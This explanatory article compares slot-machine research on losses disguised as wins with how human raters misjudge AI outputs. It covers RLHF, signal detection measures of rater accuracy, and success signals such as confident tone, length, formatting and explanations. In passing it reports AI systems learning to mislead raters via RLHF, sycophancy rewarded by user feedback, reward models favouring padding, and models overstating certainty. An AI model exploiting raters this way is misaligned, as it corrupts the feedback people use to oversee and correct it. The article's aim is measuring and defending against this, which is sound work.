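# How Feedback Design Can Make Human Evaluators Misjudge an AI System's Performance

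## What slot machines and AI ratings have in common, and where they differ

In human evaluation of AI, people judge a system's outputs, such as answers, summaries or code. Developers use these judgements to compare and train models, so a mistaken judgement can affect the product. A rater is anyone who judges outputs, whether for pay or as an ordinary user giving feedback. The rater sees the output and whatever surrounds it on the screen. The output's real quality is how good it is by a check that does not depend on the rater's impression, such as a known answer, a full suite of software tests or an expert's audit. A false approval is a favourable rating for an output that fails such a check.

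Since the early 1990s, gambling researchers have studied a similar gap between how slot machine players did and how they think they did. The result of each spin is a sum of money, so researchers can measure it exactly and compare it with the player's impression. In several experiments, changing the sounds and pictures changed players' impressions even though the money stayed the same. How far this applies to AI ratings depends on how both the ratings and the machines work.

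### How a rating reaches the model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the common forms of rating. A chat product may put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A rating task may ask for a score from 1 to 5, where 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Most often, the rater sees two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. Raters sometimes also record how much better it is, but developers have tended to discard that information and keep only the choice. Professional workforces produce the datasets used for the most popular models, and users add to them when they click a rating.

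No workforce could rate every answer that a model writes during training, so developers build a stand-in. They take a language model and fit it to the choices that raters made. The result is a reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and outputs a single number. If answer A gets the score a and answer B gets the score b, the standard formula (the Bradley-Terry model of preference) puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

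1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When A and B have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being picked, and when A leads by two points, the chance is 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave it. With A two points ahead, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater picked A and 2.13 if the rater picked B, so an unlikely choice has a large effect on the scores.

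The formula does not account for whether A was right. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in such data is often only better than the other answer, and that both may be wrong.

In the last step, the model under training answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It can also use ratings from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o for which the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal.

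RLHF is now only one part of this kind of training. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now train models on the result of that check. They also use AI models in place of human raters. Outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models, according to Lambert, so they cannot say how much of a given model's behaviour comes from human ratings.

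### One spin on nine lines

An old-fashioned slot machine has three reels and one payline, and a player can easily keep track of how much they have bet and won. A multiline video machine has up to five reels and lets the player bet on many lines at once, some straight and others zigzagging across the screen.

*The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a player who bets 10 cents on each of nine lines, 90 cents in all. One line pays 40 cents, so the player has lost 50 cents. But the winning symbols move, a coloured line joins them, and a jingle plays, much as it would if the spin had paid $1.80. If all nine lines had failed, the machine would have gone quiet.

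Such spins are common. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) analysed all 259,440,000 possible outcomes of the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, using design documents obtained under freedom of information law. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Lines played | Wins | Paid back less than the stake | Paid nothing | Share of celebrated spins that lost money |
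|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 3.8% | 88.1% | 32% |
| 6 | 8.7% | 10.7% | 80.6% | 55% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% | 56% |

From six lines upward, a player who hears the machine celebrate has more likely lost money than won it.

Researchers have concentrated on three features of slot machines. One is the winning sound, which includes the chime that plays while the counter climbs and the tune that follows a larger payout. This sound is a success signal, meaning something that suggests a good result without being part of it. A confident tone in an AI answer and a message saying that the task is done are also success signals.

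The 40-cent spin is a loss disguised as a win, a term Dixon and colleagues introduced in 2010 for a spin that pays back less than the stake but is celebrated like a win. The 40 cents is a partial return, a result that gives something back but less than it cost, and the jingle is a success signal. The two can occur separately. Without the jingle, the same 40 cents would be an ordinary partial loss.

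A near-miss is a failure that looks close to a success. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review of 51 studies, describes the classic form, in which two jackpot symbols stop on the payline, the third stops just above or below it, and the spin pays nothing. Many slot machines have reels weighted to make this happen more often than it would by chance. Of the 51 studies, 40 covered only near-misses, 10 covered only disguised losses, and one covered both.

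### Sorting outcomes by one cue

The stake and the payout are both on the screen, and a player can spot a disguised loss by simply subtracting one from the other. Novices still tend to ignore the counters. In the 2013 paper, Dixon and colleagues call this a failure of categorisation, in which the player counts the spin as a win because it looks and sounds like one.

Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour to Show That Negative Sounds Can Reveal the True...*, give the fullest account of how players might use sound to tell wins from losses. It is very hard to work out a result from the reels when a win can run straight, zigzag or come from "scatter" symbols that pay outside the lines. In laboratory studies of categorisation, people usually try to solve complicated sorting problems with a single dimension, and they solve them faster when one dimension is enough. On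 a slot machine, sound is the obvious candidate because most spins are full losses and end in silence, while every true win comes with a celebration.

On Lobstermania at 15 lines, the rule "sound means win, silence means loss" sorts about 82% of spins correctly, but every error counts a loss as a win. Over a long session, a player using the rule would count about 33 wins per 100 spins when there were 14.

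Real players do not follow the rule that strictly. The gamblers in the 2013 experiment had 28 wins and 28 disguised losses in each session, so if they had followed it strictly, they would have counted 56 wins. With the sound on, their average estimate was 36. Probably only some players rely on the cue, or players rely on it only for some spins. More players did classify the disguised losses correctly when a negative sound replaced the jingle, as the account predicts.

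The same error can arise in other ways. In 2010 Dixon and colleagues proposed that players may interpret a disguised loss as a win because it feels like one. Novices' skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose about as much after a disguised loss as after a win. In the later paper they also allow that players may judge each spin correctly and then confuse the two in memory. With AI, this kind of memory error would be more likely to affect a user who fills in a satisfaction survey at the end of the month than a rater who scores each answer immediately.

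A rater judging a long answer is in a position much like the slot machine player's. Checking 300 lines of generated code means running them against good tests, and checking a legal summary with a dozen citations means opening all twelve. Tone, length, neat formatting and a closing line that reports success are easy to notice. They may even accompany real quality often enough to be worth noticing, as the jingle accompanies real wins. But the player can tell whether a spin made money with one subtraction on the machine's counter, while the rater has no counter and might need an hour to check the answer.

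So the pull towards an easy cue could be stronger for raters than for gamblers, but this is a prediction. The research on single-dimension sorting used categorisation puzzles, and paid raters, unlike casino players, work to detailed instructions. Lambert describes designing rating interfaces as more an art than a science, because the effects of small changes are "not well-studied".

### Thomas's argument about AI-written code

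Rachel Thomas, who writes for the AI company fast.ai, applies the disguised loss directly to AI in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026). Vibe coding means using AI to generate large amounts of code that often nobody intends to read. Thomas starts from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of flow, a state of absorbed concentration in which a person has clear clues to how well the work is going. Multiline slot machines produce the absorption but give false clues. In her example, a player bets 20 cents, gets 15 back and hears celebratory sounds.

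She argues that vibe coding does the same. The visible signs of an AI agent working and the amount of code it produces seem like evidence of productivity, and can trigger the same feelings as the jingle. Developers discover the bugs hours, weeks or months later. Her main example is the software developer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months building tools with an AI agent. He felt great about quite a few of them, but then found that he did not use them or that they did not work as he had expected.

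This is an argument by analogy. Thomas ran no experiment, and Ronacher's story includes no comparison, so we can't tell whether he would have felt as pleased with the tools if the agent had worked in silence. The casino evidence is stronger because it comes from holding the payout fixed while changing the sound, and the essay has no such control.

Her only measurements come from an experiment on experienced open-source developers in the first half of 2025. They believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when their tasks had taken 19% longer. The misjudgement is large and in the direction that supports her argument. But the experiment compared work with AI to work without it and did not vary the signs of progress that the developers saw, so it cannot show whether those signs caused the error.

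The slowdown result is also dated. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the experiment, reported that in a follow-up, ten of the original developers finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less. METR considers these figures weak evidence and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. It still warns that developers' own reports of their speed can be quite unreliable. Thomas can still cite the gap between felt and measured speed in early 2025, but there is now much less evidence for her suggestion that AI coding is typically a net loss.

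### Where the comparison fails

Each spin of a slot machine is random, and the odds do not improve with play. The simulator in the 2013 sound experiment returned about 89 cents for every dollar staked, close to the payback rate of real machines in Ontario. An AI model's next answer may well be better, because the user words the request better or because the developer has trained a new version. Continuing after a bad answer can therefore make sense, but continuing after a bad spin does not, at least as a way to make money. A rater's mistaken approval can also enter the data that trains the next model, whereas a gambler's mistaken belief that a session went well does not change the machine.

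Gamblers and raters also differ in what they stand to lose. A casino gambler stakes money and loses it within seconds. A paid rater who approves faulty code may never run it, and so may lose nothing. The idea of a partial return hardly applies to that rater, who has staked nothing. An ordinary user does lose time and effort, but often after rating the answer. Laboratory gamblers fall somewhere between casino gamblers and paid raters. In the 2010 experiment, the researchers gave each participant 200 dollars to put into the machine and let them win up to 20 dollars for themselves.

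Slot machines and AI systems also differ in who makes the signals of success. Designers build them into casino games deliberately. Dixon and colleagues (2010) repeat one designer's remark, collected by the anthropologist Natasha Schüll, that "positive reinforcement hides loss". OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness and safety among the things it tries to reward, along with whether users like the answer, so Thomas overstates the case in saying that language models, too, are explicitly engineered to maximise the user's psychological reaction. A model can still pick up pleasing habits that nobody asked for because raters reward them, and OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Some success signals around AI do come from designers, such as a progress display or a green tick in a coding tool. A developer can easily remove those, but a confident tone learned in training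 is harder to notice and remove.

The largest difficulty is that the gambling studies did not measure quality ratings. Barton and colleagues collected work on skin conductance, heart rate, brain activity, pauses between spins, length of play and choice of game. Researchers usually measure misjudgement with the win estimate, in which players say after a session how many spins they think paid more than the stake. The closest measure to a thumbs-up is a task that Scarfe and colleagues describe from earlier work in the same laboratory, in which players classified single outcomes as wins or losses. On a standard game, most players called the disguised losses wins.

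Winning sounds raised the gamblers' win estimates in the 2013 study but did not change how pleasant they rated the session. When asked to choose between the two sessions, 66 of 91 preferred the one with sound, though both had paid exactly the same, and most of those 66 gave the sound as their reason. Preferring a session for its sound is a matter of taste, but a rater who is asked which of two answers is correct and prefers the one that sounds better has misjudged them.

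## Measuring the gap between ratings and real quality

Slot machine researchers can check players' impressions against exact payouts, but anyone who collects ratings of AI outputs first has to check the real quality of a set of outputs. Raters then judge those outputs in the usual way. Comparing their ratings with the checked quality shows how often they approve failing outputs. It also helps show whether they do so because they can't tell good outputs from bad or because they are too willing to approve.

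### Building the test

The developer should write down what counts as success before collecting any ratings, because someone who chooses the definition afterward could choose one that favors the result they want. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual points from human and AI peer reviews of Nature-family papers. The top-rated human reviewers did best on factual correctness, at 92.3%, and the three AI systems scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower. But when a point had to be correct, highly significant and backed by enough evidence, GPT-5.2 did best at 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the same human reviewers.

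The answer key needs a separate class for partial successes, even if the developer later counts them as failures, because they have some merit that a rater could reasonably approve. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an audit of AI advice in African primary healthcare, graded 1,469 responses this way. It found that 83% fully addressed the clinical issues, 14% mostly addressed them and 3.3% partially did. The success rate is 83% or 97%, depending on whether responses that mostly addressed the issues count as successes.

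Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give a good example of an answer key in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reading questions that three to five people had already answered without a time limit to settle the right answers, and programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. Their raters had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the key checked the programs much more strictly than the raters did. Raters' verdicts on the programs correlated with each other at 0.63 but with the full test results at only 0.49. A developer who has only measured agreement between raters therefore doesn't know whether the raters are right.

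Some researchers plant errors in outputs instead. This is cheaper, but it doesn't guarantee that the other outputs are sound. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested AI judges on answers, some of which repeated a planted false claim. People then reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the claim. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, genuine error, in two the answer had the wrong label, and one was unclear. The developer should therefore recheck the answer key where raters disagree with it. They should also recheck some cases where raters agree with it, or every correction will favour the raters.

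The sample also needs plenty of failures, because a rater who approves everything looks accurate when nearly everything is good. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic evaluators with human labels on whether an AI agent had followed policy. None matched the labels better than a rule that always output "compliant."

Raters should then judge the sample in their normal interface, with the usual instructions, time limit and success signals. If the everyday tool shows a green tick and the test version leaves it out, the test measures a different task. Raters also shouldn't know which system produced an output. Wen and colleagues hid this from their raters and never showed a rater the same question twice.

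To measure how a particular signal affects ratings, the developer can randomly assign raters to see the same outputs with or without it. Comparing two models is harder because they fail on different questions. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that both versions of their model got wrong, so that neither version had an easier set.

### From approvals to two measures

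Suppose a developer has 200 outputs, of which 80 are correct, 60 are partial and 60 are plain failures. The developer counts the partial outputs as failures. Raters approve 72 of the correct outputs, 36 of the partial ones and 6 of the plain failures.

Overall, raters approve 57% of the outputs when only 40% are correct. This 17-point gap is a net figure, because the 42 false approvals partly cancel against 8 correct outputs that raters rejected. Raters who made 42 errors in each direction would have no gap at all. The developer needs two separate rates:

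- The hit rate is the share of correct outputs that raters approve, here 72 of 80, or 90%.
- The false approval rate is the share of failing outputs that raters approve, here 42 of 120, or 35%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception under uncertainty, turns these rates into a measure of ability and a measure of willingness to approve. It assumes that each output leaves the rater with an impression of quality somewhere on a single scale. Good outputs tend to land higher than bad ones, but the two bell curves overlap, and the rater approves anything above a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which in the terms used here are

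d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false approval rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false approval rate)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(35%) is −0.39. In the example, d′ is about 1.67 and c is about −0.45.

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. It is zero when raters approve good and bad outputs at the same rate. Leniency, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative value means raters lean towards approval. If a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) handled this with a log-linear correction, which usually adds half an approval to the count and one output to the total, so that zero approvals out of 60 becomes 0.8%.

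Raters had much more trouble detecting partial failures than plain ones, which the single d′ of 1.67 doesn't show. Partial outputs make up 36 of the 42 false approvals. Calculated separately, d′ is 2.56 for telling correct outputs from plain failures but only 1.03 for telling correct outputs from partial ones. The pooled d′ also depends on the mix of failures. With 30 partial outputs and 90 plain failures, the same raters would have a false approval rate of 22.5% and a d′ of 2.04. A developer comparing two rounds of rating should either keep the mix fixed or report the classes separately.

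*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses another measure, "false trust", the share of approved answers that are wrong. In the example it is 42 of 114, or 37%. The measure helps someone decide whether to rely on an approved output, but it changes with the quality of the model. If 90% of the outputs were correct, only about 4% of these raters' approvals would be wrong, though they would still approve 35% of the failures.

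When raters choose between two answers, the developer can pair a correct answer with a failing one and count how often raters pick the failing one. Under the same assumptions, the probability of a right choice is the share of the standard normal distribution below d′/√2. The raters in the example would choose a partial answer over a correct one about 23% of the time. Leniency can't affect a forced choice, because the rater has to pick one answer, but a success signal on the worse answer can still mislead the rater.

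### Why the two measures need different remedies

The developer could ask the raters in the example to be stricter or give them a better display, such as one with test results beside the code. Suppose that asking for strictness moves c to 0 without changing d′, and that raters with the better display approve 70 correct outputs, 15 partial ones and 5 plain failures.

| | Correct outputs approved | Failing outputs approved | d′ | c | Wrong verdicts out of 200 |
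|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters | 72 of 80 (90%) | 42 of 120 (35%) | 1.67 | −0.45 | 50 |
| Stricter raters | about 64 of 80 (80%) | about 24 of 120 (20%) | 1.67 | 0 | 40 |
| Better display | 70 of 80 (88%) | 20 of 120 (17%) | 2.12 | −0.09 | 30 |

Stricter raters approve fewer failures, but they wrongly reject twice as many correct outputs, 16 instead of 8. This may be worthwhile if a false approval does much more harm than a wrong rejection. The better display reduces false approvals further and loses only two correct outputs. The figure of 24 is slightly low because it treats all the failures as one group. If partial outputs have their own curve, the stricter raters would approve about 25 of those 60, and about 28 failures in all.

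Instructions and pay mainly affect a rater's criterion. According to *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), changing the payoffs in experiments on people shifts their criterion without changing d′, their capacity to perceive the difference. To raise d′, raters need better evidence or more time to use it. But a penalty for false approvals may also lead a rater to check more carefully, which can raise d′ too. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models as judges. Attempts to bias their answers reliably shifted the criterion in all 14 comparisons where it could shift, but also changed d′ in three.

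A success signal can affect either c or d′. A line saying "task complete" at the end of every output would probably raise approvals of good and bad work alike, which the developer would see as greater leniency, or a lower c. If the line appeared mostly on failing outputs, raters would find good and bad work harder to tell apart, and d′ would fall. So a low c doesn't prove that the raters are careless, and removing the line might reduce their leniency more than telling them to be strict.

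### How well people judge AI outputs

Palod and colleagues asked high school graduates, recruited online, to judge AI answers that they probably could not check themselves. Each person saw eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 saw a different display. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's rates.

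| Shown with the question | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

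Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Measured by d′, the full reasoning helped about as much, though people who saw it were also more lenient. But each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so each d′ has a margin of error of roughly ±0.36, and the study is too small to rank the displays. The firmest result is that people who saw the answer alone did little better than guessing.

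Experts can also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking the output of an AI system that evaluates teaching videos flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If unflagged outputs count as approved, d′ is 1.13 and c is −0.72, so these experts were more lenient than the raters in the worked example. They also revised their ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). Some evidently noticed an error but left their rating unchanged. Developers should therefore measure the rating that enters the training data as well as whether the rater noticed a problem.

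Many studies report only accuracy, which mixes the two kinds of error. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that medical trainees were 55% accurate at detecting AI hallucinations, and 44.2% accurate in complex cases. Those figures don't show whether the trainees accepted false statements or rejected true ones, so it is unclear what training they need.

Developers who replace raters with an AI judge can use the same measures. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, an AI judge passed 39.9% of the task attempts that human raters had marked as failures, and failed 1.8% of those they had marked as passes. This gives a d′ of 2.35 and a c of −0.92. The judge could tell good work from bad fairly well but was very lenient. Moving its threshold to the midpoint would bring both error rates to about 12%, if the equal-curve assumption holds.

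### What slot machine researchers measure

*Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* (Graydon, Stange and Dixon, 2018) groups the evidence that players mistake losses for wins into bodily, behavioural and verbal responses. Only the verbal responses come from asking players what they think happened.

The win estimate is a total, like an overall approval rate. In the 2013 sound experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the average estimate of 36 could come from players who counted all 28 wins and 8 disguised losses, or 18 of each. Players also answer from memory, and many are probably guessing. In the first experiment by Scarfe and colleagues, each session of 200 spins had 27 true wins. Players who began with the standard sounds estimated an average of 50 wins for that session, with a standard deviation of 33.

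When players label individual spins as wins or losses, researchers can calculate a hit rate and a false approval rate. But labeling is less natural than rating, because it draws players' attention to whether each spin was a win or a loss, which they might not otherwise consider.

Skin conductance rises when a person sweats slightly, and researchers record it from electrodes on the fingers in the seconds after a spin. Dixon, Larche and colleagues (2017) explain in *Near-Misses and Stop Buttons in Slot Machine Play* that both pleasure and frustration can raise it. Barton and colleagues found that near-misses produced large skin conductance responses in 10 of 11 studies, although a near-miss pays nothing. So the similar responses to wins and disguised losses in the 2010 experiment suggest that players may have mistaken the losses for wins, but don't establish it. Dixon and colleagues also found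 in that experiment that players' hearts slowed more after real wins than after disguised losses, so at least one bodily response distinguished the two.

The pause before the next spin is the time from the last reel stopping to the player pressing the button. Players usually pause longer after larger wins, and researchers interpret the pause as a brief celebration. Unlike skin conductance, the pause can separate excitement from reward. In *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth*, players of the puzzle game rated near-misses as more arousing than ordinary losses but paused for about 1.9 seconds after either, compared with 12 seconds after a win.

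The pause can also reflect an effect that doesn't show in the win estimate. Scarfe and colleagues compared players whose first game had the usual jingle on disguised losses with players who heard a negative sound on all losses. The two groups gave similar win estimates, but pauses after disguised losses were closer to pauses after small wins in the jingle group. Perhaps sound changed how the spins felt without changing what players believed, or the estimates were too scattered to show a change in belief. A player may also just wait for a sound to finish. Developers who log how long users spend on an answer have a similar problem, since users may linger because the answer is impressive or because it looks suspicious.

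### When there is no certain answer

Many of the tasks people give AI systems have no answer key. The usual substitute is an expert audit, and the experts need advantages that the raters lacked, such as unlimited time, the original sources and the means to run the code. Hiding the raters' verdicts and any success signals outside the output also helps. Without these measures, the experts may repeat the raters' mistakes, and the audit will then overstate the raters' accuracy. General impressions affect the results less when experts answer separate questions, like those on correctness, significance and evidence in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, than when they give a single overall grade.

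For some outputs, the developer can wait to see whether the code breaks or whether a customer writes again about a problem an AI agent had supposedly solved. Such outcomes don't depend on how polished the output looked, but they mostly exist for outputs that someone approved and used. In the worked example, the developer would eventually learn that 42 of the 114 approved outputs had failed, but would learn nothing about the 86 rejected ones. To calculate the hit rate or the false approval rate, they would also have to try out some of the rejected outputs, where that is safe. Outcomes can also reflect luck, or repairs that a user made without telling anyone.

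A majority vote doesn't show how often experts disagree, as they sometimes will. Random mistakes in the answer key make raters look worse than they are. If 10% of the outputs labelled correct were really failures, and 10% of those labelled failures were really correct, the measured d′ in the example would fall from 1.67 to about 1.26 even if the raters' judgments stayed the same. The developer can calculate the results twice, counting the disputed outputs first as successes and then as failures, and trust a comparison only if it holds both times. If experts disagree about most of the outputs, as can happen with a vague policy, the developer needs to settle what the policy requires before measuring how well anyone applies it.

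## Success signals: from winning sounds to confident, polished answers

The 2013 slot machine sound experiment by Dixon and colleagues is comparable to showing raters the same outputs with and without a success signal. It gives the clearest evidence that a signal alone can change how well people think they have done, but the change was small.

### What the winning sounds changed

The researchers recruited 96 slot machine players, 74 of them at the entrance to a slots venue in Ontario and the rest through online classified ads. Each player bet one credit on each of nine lines in two blocks of 200 spins. Both blocks contained the same 28 wins, 28 disguised losses and 144 full losses, in opposite orders. In one block, the wins and disguised losses came with a rolling sound and a jingle lasting 1.5 to 12 seconds. In the other, the simulator was silent, but the winning symbols still moved and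 a line joined them. The researchers varied which block came first.

Players estimated an average of 36 wins in the block with sound and 33 in the silent block, when the true number was 28. The sound therefore raised their estimates by about three wins in 200 spins. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but players overestimated by five even without sound. The moving symbols might explain some of that error, though the experiment can't show this because both blocks had them.

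Dixon and colleagues also give the overestimates as 24% with sound and 15% without. These percentages match 8 and 5 each divided by 33, the estimate for the silent block. As shares of the true count, the overestimates would be about 29% and 18%.

Sound had a much clearer effect on preference: 66 of 91 players (73%) chose the block that had it. Of the slot machine results, this one is the most similar to a rater's choice between two AI answers. If a developer fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices, the block with sound would score about one point higher than the silent one, even though the two blocks did not differ in payout.

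Most of the 66 probably chose by taste, since 42 named the sounds as their reason and only five others said they thought they had won more. But a reward model trained only on raters' choices can't take their reasons into account. When two answers are equally good, or seem so to a rater who can't check them, even a mild preference for one style can decide the choice.

Players' hearts slowed after payouts, but no more with sound than without. Sound made no detectable difference to how pleasant players found the session, or to any of six scales on a game experience questionnaire, which covered feelings such as competence, flow and tension. It did raise skin conductance, and players rated the block with sound slightly more exciting, at 1.0 compared with 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. Dixon and colleagues infer from the preference result that players enjoyed the extra arousal, which is hard to reconcile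 with the pleasantness ratings. The University of Waterloo went further in its publicity piece, *What does winning sound like to you?*, claiming that sound effects make losing players feel like winners, but three extra wins are weak evidence for that claim.

The jingle carried some information, because half the spins that set it off were real wins, compared with 14% of spins overall. It misled players because the other half were losses. The same check applies to success signals around AI outputs. If a signal is more likely to accompany good outputs than bad ones, raters have some reason to use it, and the errors come from relying on it too much. If it is equally likely to accompany either, it can only add error or taste to the ratings.

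### Length, formatting and jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came close to varying one feature of an AI answer at a time. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen a feature, such as length, and then rewrite the result to weaken it, so GPT-4o had rewritten both versions in each pair. The prompts for making an answer longer or more structured told it to change nothing else. For length, structure, jargon and flattery, crowdworkers with experience of AI tasks compared 100 pairs per feature, with three people judging each pair. The researchers used the majority choice and dropped ties and split votes.

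In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked at ordinary answers instead. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Each person saw up to four models' answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues estimated how ratings changed with each feature of the text, adjusting for the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen.

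The table compares the two studies. Its middle column comes from 2,500 ordinary comparisons in a reward model's training data, which Bharadwaj and colleagues also analysed.

| Feature | Preferred in rewritten pairs | Preferred in ordinary comparisons, when only one answer had it | Rating change in PRISM per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 34% | not reported | +5.6 points |
| Lists and structure | about 90% | 66% | +1.9 points |
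| Jargon | 21% | 54% | not measured |

The results for length seem to conflict. Raters rejected the longer version of an answer two times out of three, but in PRISM longer answers scored higher. The PRISM effect was moderate compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst answers to a question, and it was smaller, at 1.8 points, when people compared two answers from the same model.

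The likely explanation is that the extra words differed. In the rewritten pairs they were mostly padding. The PRISM answers were short, with a median of 57 words, so a longer one may well have contained more information. People did perceive longer answers as more factual and informative, but Chen and colleagues did not check whether they were. Length is therefore probably some indication of quality in ordinary answers, but little or none once a model has learned to pad. Reward models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues scored the padded version higher 60% of the time, so they had learned to favor length in a way that people did not when comparing the two versions side by side.

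Taste also plays a part. In PRISM, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

Formatting had the strongest effect in the rewritten pairs. People preferred the structured version about nine times out of ten, roughly as often as the reward models did. This need not be an error, because a list can be easier to read and raters may reasonably count that when asked which answer is better. It becomes an error if a list makes raters more likely to accept a wrong answer. Neither study checked the answers against a key, so neither can show whether this happens. The rewriting also kept quality only roughly constant. In the published example, only the longer answer about exercise recommends at least 30 minutes a day.

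When two answers differed only in jargon, raters chose the technical version just 21% of the time, yet in ordinary comparisons they slightly favoured answers with jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when nothing else differs. Jargon may also accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, in which case raters would be right to give it some credit. The test questions were single sentences from a public chatbot site, so specialists rating work in their own field might react differently.

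### Certainty

A confident tone is the AI signal most like a jingle, and language models add it without being asked. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. In one case, a radiologist had written that a lung disease might explain an empty space behind the breastbone, and the model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause. Most of the models raised the certainty of a text 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Repeated paraphrasing can increase the effect. One Claude model raised the certainty of 20% of medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

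How certain such text sounds is therefore a weaker guide to the evidence than it should be. But the researchers measured only how certain the text sounded, not whether anyone approved of it. In their validation study, 129 people compared 240 pairs of texts and agreed only weakly about which sounded more certain (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because raters perceive this tone so differently, it may not shift all their ratings in the same direction.

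In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Seeing the answer made them 5.6 to 7 percentage points more accurate, but their confidence rose by far more. Some of them also saw how confident the model was, which did not significantly improve their accuracy further but made them more overconfident than the answer alone did. The model's confidence was informative, since answers with more than 90% confidence improved people's accuracy and those between 80% and 90% did not, but people seem to have been reassured by both.

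Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Hosking and colleagues that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Chen and colleagues' own data give less reason for concern. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference to ratings in PRISM (0.05 points), although refusals and disclaimers lowered them by about two points. The cautious phrases include safety warnings as well as doubts about a claim, so this is only an indirect test of tone.

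Confidence scores may also have little influence when people have better evidence. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players worked with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving its final answer. A researcher used video recordings to note what players cited when they revised their answers. They cited agreement between the AI systems in 55% of decisions and confidence scores in only 2%. When they followed a confidence score, they were right 52% of the time. The systems came from different builders, and a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

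### Explanations

Most AI answers come with some reasoning, and a rater might treat an argument as a sign that the answer is right. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested this while holding the answers' real quality constant. For each of 100 common-sense questions, they took the right answer and one wrong answer from the benchmark. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. Five people rated each answer's plausibility in each condition, from 1 for impossible to 5 for very likely. The figures below are averages across the paper's two sets of 50 questions.

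| Shown with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.9 |
| Argument for it | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.0 |
| Argument against it | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.1 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.2 |

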